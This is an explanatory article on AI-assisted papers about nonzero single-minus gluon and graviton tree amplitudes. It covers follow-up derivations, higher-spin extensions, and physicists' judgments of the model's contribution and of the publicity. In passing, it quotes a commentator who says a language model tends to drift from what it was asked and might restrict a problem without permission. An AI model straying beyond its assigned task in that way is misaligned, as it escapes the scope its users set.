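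The proof holds for any number of gluons, but it doesn't test the values of A, because it would also hold for any other function of the same signs. Supersymmetry doesn't test them either, since A contains no η's. For n particles, A comes from the gluon paper, and the paper's only independent check of the result is for three particles, where the superamplitude was already known.

They also compared the superamplitude with the Grassmannian integral, a formula that produces other tree amplitudes of the theory. The integral reproduces everything in the superamplitude except A. They suggest that the chambers of A are regions in the space of the numbers c_i in λ_i = c_iλ. This cannot be right as it stands, because every c_i is 1 in the gluon paper's frame, yet A still takes the values −1, 0 and 1 as the λ̃'s vary.

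### Supergravity

The corresponding theory for gravitons is N=8 supergravity, which has eight η's for each particle. Its superamplitude has the same alignment factor, with M in place of A.

This construction supports the graviton paper's prefactor for a general frame, which has no published derivation. The term with eight factors of η_n has the published prefactor, with an absolute value around each bracket. The absolute values are needed because the amplitude must stay the same when both spinors of a graviton change sign. The paper containing this construction also corrects a footnote by Guevara and colleagues, which says that M contains n − 1 powers of the reference spinor. The correct number is 2(n − 2), since M has n − 2 square brackets and each contributes two powers. The two numbers agree for three gravitons.

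Brandhuber and colleagues also state that M's general properties, including permutation symmetry, the right scaling, and being built from absolute values of brackets, fix M_123 and M_1234 up to an overall factor. This is correct for three gravitons, but for four the properties they list are not enough. The sum of the squares of all six brackets has them too, but it is 56 in the example where M_1234 = 8 and 20 in the earlier example where M_1234 = 4, so it is not a constant multiple of M_1234. The soft theorem would exclude it, because M must go to zero as any graviton's energy does, and the sum of squares doesn't. For five or more gravitons, the paper relies on the original stripped amplitudes.

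The change from signs to absolute values made the authors suspect a double copy, a relation that builds gravity amplitudes out of two gluon-like factors. They could not say what the two factors were.

### Gravitons from gluons

Mattia Serrani and Evgeny Skvortsov of the University of Mons found a relation of this kind in *Amplitudes in self-dual (higher-spin) theories*, which first appeared in April 2026. They start from the light-cone gauge, where self-dual theories have only three-line vertices. Each vertex in self-dual gravity has a factor [A,B]², and they treat one [A,B] as the gluon vertex and the other as a replacement for the gluons' colour. The second factor can replace colour because it obeys the same algebraic rule (the Jacobi identity) as the constants that describe how colours combine.

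A known method for sorting gluon diagrams by colour therefore works for gravitons too. The graviton amplitude becomes a sum over orderings that start with graviton 1 and end with graviton n. Each ordering contributes a gluon amplitude multiplied by a "ladder" of brackets, in which each new graviton is paired with the sum of those before it. With four gravitons,

M_1234 = [12][12,3] A_1234 + [13][13,2] A_1324.

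In the example with λ̃ = (1, 0), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (−3, −4), the ladders are 5 and −3 and the gluon amplitudes are 1 and −1, so the sum is (5)(1) + (−3)(−1) = 8, which is the value from the graviton paper.

Serrani and Skvortsov derive the three- and four-gluon amplitudes themselves and then obtain the symmetric four-graviton formula. They drop constant factors, so their calculation confirms how the amplitude depends on the momenta but not the factor of ½ in front. For five gluons they work out one contribution as an illustration, and for more than five they take A from the gluon paper.

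They do not evaluate the sum for five gravitons, but the gluon product formula makes this easy. For the earlier five-graviton example, with outgoing z̃'s of 0, 1, 3 and 9, the six orderings give:

| Order | Ladder | Gluon amplitude | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | −115 | −1 | 115 |
| 1, 2, 4, 3, 5 | 17 | 1 | 17 |
| 1, 3, 2, 4, 5 | 69 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 4, 2, 5 | 405 | 1 | 405 |
| 1, 4, 2, 3, 5 | −63 | 0 | 0 |
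| 1, 4, 3, 2, 5 | −243 | −1 | 243 |

The total is 780, as the graviton paper's recursion and product formula both require.

The sum also works where the graviton product formula fails. If the outgoing z̃'s are 0, 1, 3 and 5, there is no outlier, and the four nonzero products are 55, 105, 45 and −25. They add up to 180, which matches the sum over Cayley trees. Whenever one graviton decays into the rest, the amplitude is a sum of at most (n − 2)! ladders, each with a coefficient of 1 or −1. This formula is still long, but much shorter than the general one in the graviton paper.

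The rearrangement changes only the vertex factors and leaves each 1/(P² + iε) unchanged, so it remains valid when the momenta align. It therefore gives a second way to calculate the graviton amplitudes for any n. This method is only partly independent, because it takes the gluon amplitudes for five or more particles from the same five authors. No one has published a proof that the sum over orderings equals the sum over trees for aligned momenta, although both come from the same Feynman diagrams.

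So far, other physicists have derived the three-graviton amplitude and, up to a constant, the four-graviton amplitude. Miller has separately proved the tree formula for unaligned momenta. The general recursion for aligned momenta, its explicit solution and the product formula are proved only in the graviton paper, though the two numerical agreements above also support them. That paper is also the only source for the claim that the Ward identity of Lw(1+∞) generates the decay amplitudes, though anyone can check the telescoping sums behind it.

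### Particles of higher spin

Serrani and Skvortsov are mainly interested in theories with massless particles of spin greater than 2. Steven Weinberg's theorem about low-energy particles had seemed to rule out any nontrivial scattering of such particles in flat spacetime. Self-dual versions of these theories exist, but their tree amplitudes vanish for generic momenta, as they do in self-dual gravity.

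The same factorization gives all of these theories nonzero amplitudes at aligned momenta. The simplest case is a higher-spin extension of self-dual Yang–Mills theory, in which three positive-helicity particles of spins 1, 2 and 3 can interact with a negative-helicity particle of spin 4. In the gluon paper's frame, the stripped amplitude for each colour ordering is the same as for gluons. The largest theory, chiral higher-spin gravity, contains every spin and every three-particle vertex whose helicities have a positive sum. The revised version of the paper on these theories sums the amplitudes of chiral higher-spin gravity over all helicities. Apart from the factor A, the result matches expressions that Dmitry Ponomarev derived in 2022 from the theory's symmetry algebra.

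That match resolves an old puzzle, in which the algebra gave nonzero quantities but the amplitudes they were supposed to describe appeared to vanish. Serrani and Skvortsov hope it will help establish a holographic duality, in which a simpler theory in fewer dimensions describes the same physics. They still have to show that the amplitudes equal Ponomarev's expressions exactly, including the factor A, which depends on how one treats the poles.

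The revised paper also repeats the calculation in spinor notation. This required an assumption, which the paper calls a "leap of faith", about how to extend the vertices to off-shell particles. The paper then shows that the extended vertices are the light-cone ones in different variables, so the spinor calculation is a useful translation but not a second independent test.

### How later papers state the rule

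In an August 2026 review, Miller keeps the old rule in a table but notes in a footnote that the amplitudes are "not identically zero but are instead distributional" in Klein space, citing the gluon paper, the graviton paper and the supersymmetric extension. Miller places the amplitudes on a two-dimensional subspace of the momentum-conservation constraint but does not mention how the restriction tightens as particles are added.

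The exception does not affect the rest of Miller's review. It still calls the one-loop all-plus amplitudes the only nontrivial ones in self-dual gravity, and argues that a holographic description of the theory needs loops to account for scattering. Serrani and Skvortsov instead base their hopes for a duality on the tree amplitudes. They disagree with Miller about whether amplitudes confined to aligned momenta contain enough information to be useful, and neither paper settles the question.

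Another paper from August, *Positive Singularities and Volumes in Scattering Amplitudes* (2026), states that single-minus gluon tree amplitudes vanish for generic momenta, whereas all-plus tree amplitudes vanish for all momenta. It credits the gluon paper with confirming an earlier conjecture about the exception for single-minus amplitudes, but does not test the result.

### Publication and follow-ups

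The bibliography of Serrani and Skvortsov's revised paper lists the supersymmetric extension as published in the *Journal of High Energy Physics* in October 2026, and the gluon and graviton papers only as preprints.

Guevara, Elizabeth Himwich and Miller are preparing a paper, announced in Miller's review, on loop integrals in the self-dual theories rather than the general formula for single-minus tree amplitudes.

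## How did physicists judge the result and the claims made for it?

Few physicists have publicly judged the graviton paper. Most published reactions concern the gluon paper, which had raised the same questions about three weeks earlier. The main exception is Jakub Krys, who wrote a PhD thesis on gluon amplitudes. He had nearly finished an essay about the gluon paper, *On theoretical physics, AI and human creativity*, when the graviton paper came out, so he added a few paragraphs on it. Matt von Hippel, a science writer who used to research amplitudes, assessed the gluon paper at length on his blog, 4gravitons, but mentioned the graviton paper only to say that it had a transcript.

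| Who | Connection with the authors or with AI companies | What they judged |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Strominger | author | the gluon paper |
| Alexandru Lupsasca | author and OpenAI employee | both papers |
| Nima Arkani-Hamed | works at the same institute as Guevara; quoted by OpenAI | the gluon paper |
| Nathaniel Craig | quoted by OpenAI | the gluon paper |
| Vasily Sotnikov | mentions none | the gluon paper |
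| Matt von Hippel | helped mentor Guevara as a master's student; Anthropic later paid him for an article | the gluon paper, and AI in physics generally |
| Krys | mentions none | both papers |

The Harvard Gazette interviewed Strominger and Lupsasca about the gluon paper but did not quote Skinner or Guevara.

### Is it a surprise that the amplitudes are nonzero?

Sotnikov, an amplitudes researcher, raised this question in a comment on von Hippel's post. He accepted that the gluon formula was new and of interest to specialists, but he objected to the suggestion that everyone had been wrong for decades, which he found in the paper's title and in a LinkedIn post by one of its authors. He wrote that people who work with helicity amplitudes should hardly be surprised that these amplitudes can be nonzero once the angle and square brackets are independent of each other. The three-particle amplitude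 exists for essentially the same reason. He hoped that referees would notice the problem.

Von Hippel agreed that someone who thought it through could have guessed there was a loophole, but he suspected few people had. He recalled that some referees of his paper about cube roots in amplitudes had told him the result was to be expected, yet he kept meeting people at conferences who were sure it was impossible. In his view, a result is worth a paper if most colleagues don't expect it, even if an expert who knew where to look could work it out.

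There is evidence for both views. Witten had come close to the loophole in 2003, and Arkani-Hamed told OpenAI that he had been curious about such "highly degenerate scattering processes" for about fifteen years. But Krys had relied on the vanishing of these amplitudes for half of his PhD, in computer code and by hand. He understood the proof and never thought to question it.

The comparison with three particles is also less close than Sotnikov suggested. Von Hippel asked him how one could tell that the amplitudes need this specific alignment rather than just independent brackets. Momentum conservation produces the alignment by itself only with three particles. With more, one has to impose the alignment and keep the small ε to find the exception, and one can't learn to do that from the three-particle case.

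Krys tried to measure how hard the loophole is to find. He gave Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, the textbook argument for gluons and turned off its web search. He used three prompts and ran each of them three or four times:

- When he asked whether the argument had any exceptions, the model mentioned loop corrections and more elegant proofs, but no special momenta.
- When he told it that someone had recently found a flaw, it searched longer and more widely but did not find the flaw.
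- When he added that the flaw lay in a specific kinematic regime, and asked which spacetime signature the regime belonged to, it found the half-collinear regime in every run.

The third prompt is a strong hint, since asking for the signature suggests that it isn't the usual one. Even so, Krys put his own chance of finding the flaw from that prompt at less than 50%. His test suggests that the hard part was doubting a textbook result, which the physicists did.

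The question of whether these graviton amplitudes vanish was largely settled before the paper appeared. The gluon paper had already stated that its construction carries over to gravity, so by March nobody who had read it would have expected them to vanish. The graviton paper added the general recursion, the product formula and the link to Lw(1+∞) symmetry. Its title, *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero*, states the least surprising part of the work and, like the gluon paper's title, omits the condition on the momenta.

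### Is it important?

Craig, a particle theorist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, gave the most favourable verdict. He told OpenAI that the gluon paper was "clearly journal-level research" and that he was already thinking about what it meant for his own group's work. Von Hippel was less enthusiastic, writing in an early March post on 4gravitons that the problem did not seem especially important to him. He did find it a bit more interesting than the minor open problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős that AI had recently solved, because physicists had first found a loophole worth exploring. A week later, his unanswered questions included whether the result would make any calculation easier or provide a starting point for new recursion relations.

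Strominger was modest about the physics, telling the Harvard Gazette that the findings would interest "the cognoscenti in some sub-field of theoretical physics".

The follow-up papers show that at least two groups found the amplitudes worth extending. Coverage of the field's annual conference, held in London in summer 2026, is weak evidence that wider interest was limited. Von Hippel went through the talks one by one on 4gravitons and didn't mention single-minus amplitudes. But he was working from slides, two speakers had not posted theirs, and he skipped the short student talks.

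In February, Arkani-Hamed said that the gluon problem was especially well suited to AI, and he hoped for a general tool that finds simple formulas. By the summer, he and Zihan Zhou had used Claude to find a general formula in a project on water waves.

### Is it quantum gravity?

OpenAI announced the graviton paper as a result "describing how particles can interact in quantum gravity". Latent Space and Krys also used the label "quantum gravity" without discussing it.

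Specialists can defend the label "quantum gravity", since gravitons are by definition quantum particles. But the paper covers only tree-level amplitudes, where the main difficulties of quantum gravity don't arise. Readers who take the term to mean the unfinished theory that reconciles general relativity with quantum mechanics will expect more than the paper contains.

A larger problem is that both of OpenAI's announcements explain that the momenta have to be specially aligned, but neither mentions Klein space or its two time directions. Someone who read only the announcements would conclude that real gluons and gravitons can interact this way under rare conditions. Latent Space does point out that the old claim still holds in the spacetime we live in, but only in a footnote that begins "To be pedantic".

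In a later post, 4gravitons' *It Got to My Field* (September 2026), von Hippel answered people who expected AI to solve quantum gravity. He thinks the problem is mainly a choice about which unwelcome consequences to accept, "not a question of technical skill". He was writing about AI in general, but his view casts doubt even on OpenAI's more modest phrase, "a small step", because if he is right, better ways of computing graviton amplitudes will not settle the problem. Guevara and colleagues are more hopeful, at least about self-dual gravity.

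### Was the model creative, or did it follow a template?

Strominger said of the gluon work that at one moment he felt as if he were working with "a creative person", but he immediately added that this was "all psychological". He also didn't know how much difference the model had made, because the physicists might have found a clever trick the next day, or never.

Von Hippel compared the internal model's twelve-hour run on the gluon problem to a project of several months by an unusually bright student. Senior researchers often notice something odd, work out some messy examples and wait for a student to tidy them up. Guevara once had a similar role himself, when von Hippel helped to mentor him. Von Hippel went through the steps one at a time:

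- A student would be unlikely to restrict the problem to a special region without an advisor's permission. A language model might do it for a poor reason, because it tends to drift from what it was asked.
- Most students could simplify the long expressions with computer algebra, perhaps after a couple of weeks of floundering.
- Guessing the general formula from the simplified examples was easy.
- The proof was not terribly difficult, but it started from an unusual idea, borrowed from time-ordered perturbation theory.

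He would have been impressed by a student who came up with that last idea, because it would have meant the student had been talking to people outside the group. A model trained on the whole literature can produce it without that initiative. He still thought the ability to produce such ideas could be useful in a field whose specialists often don't know each other's methods.

Krys rated the same work more highly than von Hippel did. He agreed that the simplification took only the skill of a PhD student, but he put his own chance of finding the proof without strong help at less than 5%. Their verdicts are closer than they sound, because von Hippel had in mind an unusually bright student with months to spend, while Krys, who doesn't count himself among the best students, was judging what he could have done alone.

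Anthropic's February roundup described the model's contribution to the gluon paper as pattern recognition, which it called useful but different from "the conceptual leap of knowing where to look". That description fits the graviton work less well, because GPT-5.2 Pro guessed a wrong formula there and derived the correct one.

Whether the model was merely following a template is a more pressing question for the graviton paper, because the model had the complete gluon proof to work from. Krys argued that this did not make the work less impressive. He wrote that gravity requires different theorems, tricks and checks at every step, and that top researchers would have needed weeks or months. He was struck by how little the prompts contained, and found "basically no strong steering" in them. He called the two papers together his personal "Move 37", after a famous move that Google DeepMind's AlphaGo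 made in a 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol.

Krys's case is weaker than it looks. He overstates how different the two calculations are. The graviton proof follows the gluon one, and the model had to add the sum over trees, the outlier condition and the matrix-tree theorem. Krys also acknowledged that he had not specialized in gravity and understood only about 30% of the graviton paper, compared with about 90% of the gluon one.

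Second, his account of the prompts is incomplete. He mentions two caveats that came with the request to generalize the gluon paper, but not the graviton recursion that the physicist also supplied. His list of the remaining prompts also omits the request to work through the on-shell limit explicitly, which was more than a nudge.

Latent Space made stronger claims than Krys. Its write-up, based on an interview with Lupsasca, describes the graviton project as an attempt to "generate new physics from scratch" and reports that the model used its new techniques "flawlessly". The transcript contradicts both descriptions, since the model started from the gluon paper and first applied the matrix-tree theorem to a wrong formula. Latent Space also concedes that the result has "a bit of a recombinant flavor", which is more accurate.

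Von Hippel and Krys both doubt that recombination and creativity are opposites. In his early March post, von Hippel argued that people also get ideas by reshuffling old ones, and then filter them using judgment built up over a career. Scientists rarely write that judgment down. Their papers leave out the false starts and often the motivation, so a model trained on text has little to learn it from. Krys made a similar point about what he called intuition. He thought the remaining human advantage was choosing which question to ask, and he was unsure how to train a model to do that.

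### How fast was it?

Lupsasca and Krys both stressed the speed of the graviton work. OpenAI wrote that the extension would have taken human authors "considerable time", and Latent Space reported that the model produced its 110 pages in a day.

Krys dated the conversation from the web address printed on the transcript, which contains the conversation's creation time in hexadecimal. The time decodes to 17 February 2026, 15 days before the paper appeared. Krys took those 15 days as the time from the original insight to publication.

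However, 17 February may be only the date of the last branch, since OpenAI had already reported the extension to gravitons on 13 February. Latent Space's figure of three weeks for checking the results also suggests a start around 11 February. Some of the prompts could therefore be earlier. The work was fast on any of these dates, but the physicists may already have had an answer when they typed the later prompts, including the request to look for a regime where the formula simplifies.

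### Does it matter that OpenAI co-wrote the paper?

Two of the five authors worked for OpenAI, whose product the papers advertise, and one of them wrote both announcements. Lupsasca was also the first scientist hired for OpenAI's science programme, and Strominger was the first person he invited to test the models. Lupsasca made the most sweeping claim for the gluon paper, telling the Harvard Gazette that it was "the first significant discovery in theoretical physics that is done by an AI". OpenAI chose the two outside physicists it quoted, and both were enthusiastic.

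This affects what outsiders can learn about the model, but not the mathematics, which anyone can check. Von Hippel complained mainly that the gluon paper gave almost no detail on how its authors had used AI. He didn't suspect them of hiding anything, because theoretical physicists normally leave out who did what. But he called this practice "entirely inappropriate for a paper showcasing emerging technologies", since readers cared more about how the authors had reached the result than about the result itself. His own last research paper, which used a language model to evolve short programs, had included samples of the model's input and output.

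Craig, by contrast, praised the gluon paper as a template for validating insights from language models. It is a reasonable template for validating the physics because it contains a proof, but it gives readers no way to check the claims about what the model did.

The graviton transcript partly addresses von Hippel's complaint. Krys was able to study the prompts, and anyone who reads closely can see the model's errors. Krys was still annoyed that the transcript left out the summaries of the model's reasoning, which ChatGPT normally shows. He assumed that OpenAI's internal model had written much of two appendices, but OpenAI has published nothing that confirms this.

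Some of the commentators have possible conflicts of interest. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, although its roundup called the model's gluon formula a meaningful step beyond earlier work in which Claude had done calculations under close supervision. Several months after von Hippel posted about the gluon paper, Anthropic paid him for an article about one of its own results. He has said that he signed no agreement with the company and that it did not change his conclusions.

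Von Hippel also thought that publicity was part of the reason for such collaborations. Professors give small projects to students mainly to train them, so a model that can do the same projects is of limited use to a professor. Working with one becomes attractive when an AI company gets in touch and wants a press release. He expected this motive to disappear once such results were routine.

### How does the March result look now?

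In August 2026, von Hippel still described AI's achievements in amplitudes as "student-level results". On 4gravitons he named some problems that would change his mind if AI solved them, among them a nine-loop calculation of a six-particle amplitude in N=4 super Yang–Mills theory. Anthropic used Claude to do that calculation within weeks, for about $1,000. Von Hippel judged it a significant next step in an established research programme, but noted that the method was already known and that another group had got most of the result with much less help from AI. He doubted that anyone could have done it this way six months earlier, when the graviton paper came out.

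Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, assembled a broader test of 50 unpublished problems that would each take a leading physicist about a day to solve. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, reports that the best models solved about 60% of them in September, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later solved nearly 90%. Raju and his colleagues then found that most of the remaining failures were errors in the human solutions, which raised the model's score to 49 out of 50.

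GPT-6 Astra needed one prompt for each problem, at an average cost of less than $3. GPT-5.2 Pro had needed nine prompts to reach the graviton product formula. The graviton problem was longer than Raju's, and nobody had published an answer to it. But it was the same kind of task, a well-defined calculation from an agreed starting point, and Raju now thinks that AI has about reached the ceiling for those. The claim that a model could do such work was striking in March. By November it would have surprised few of the physicists Kagan-Kans interviewed, one of whom, Andreas Karch, keeps AI agents running almost around the clock. (OpenAI gives Karch his subscription for free.)

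An 83-page paper from late November, which presents a quantum theory of gravity, is harder to check. Venkatesa Chandrasekaran developed the theory with GPT-6 Astra and, according to *GPT-6 Astra Helped Write a Quantum Gravity Theory* (Faisal, 2026), works both at Stanford and on OpenAI's reasoning team. In *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, Oppenheim (2026) replied that the paper "doesn't even come close" to establishing such a theory. Oppenheim, who works on a rival approach, had a group of Claude agents list 21 known obstacles to theories of this type. By their count, the paper solves one, sidesteps seven, gets past six by assumption and does not mention the other seven.

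Oppenheim pointed out that computers can now check every step of a mathematical proof, but nothing similar exists for physics. He proposed quickly testing any candidate theory by asking whether it derives black hole entropy by counting microscopic states, whether it has the symmetry of general relativity, and whether it reduces to general relativity in the classical limit. These tests don't apply to the March paper, which starts from Einstein's theory and an equation that specialists accept rather than proposing a new theory. A sceptical reader can put five momenta into both the recursion and the product formula and see whether each gives 780.
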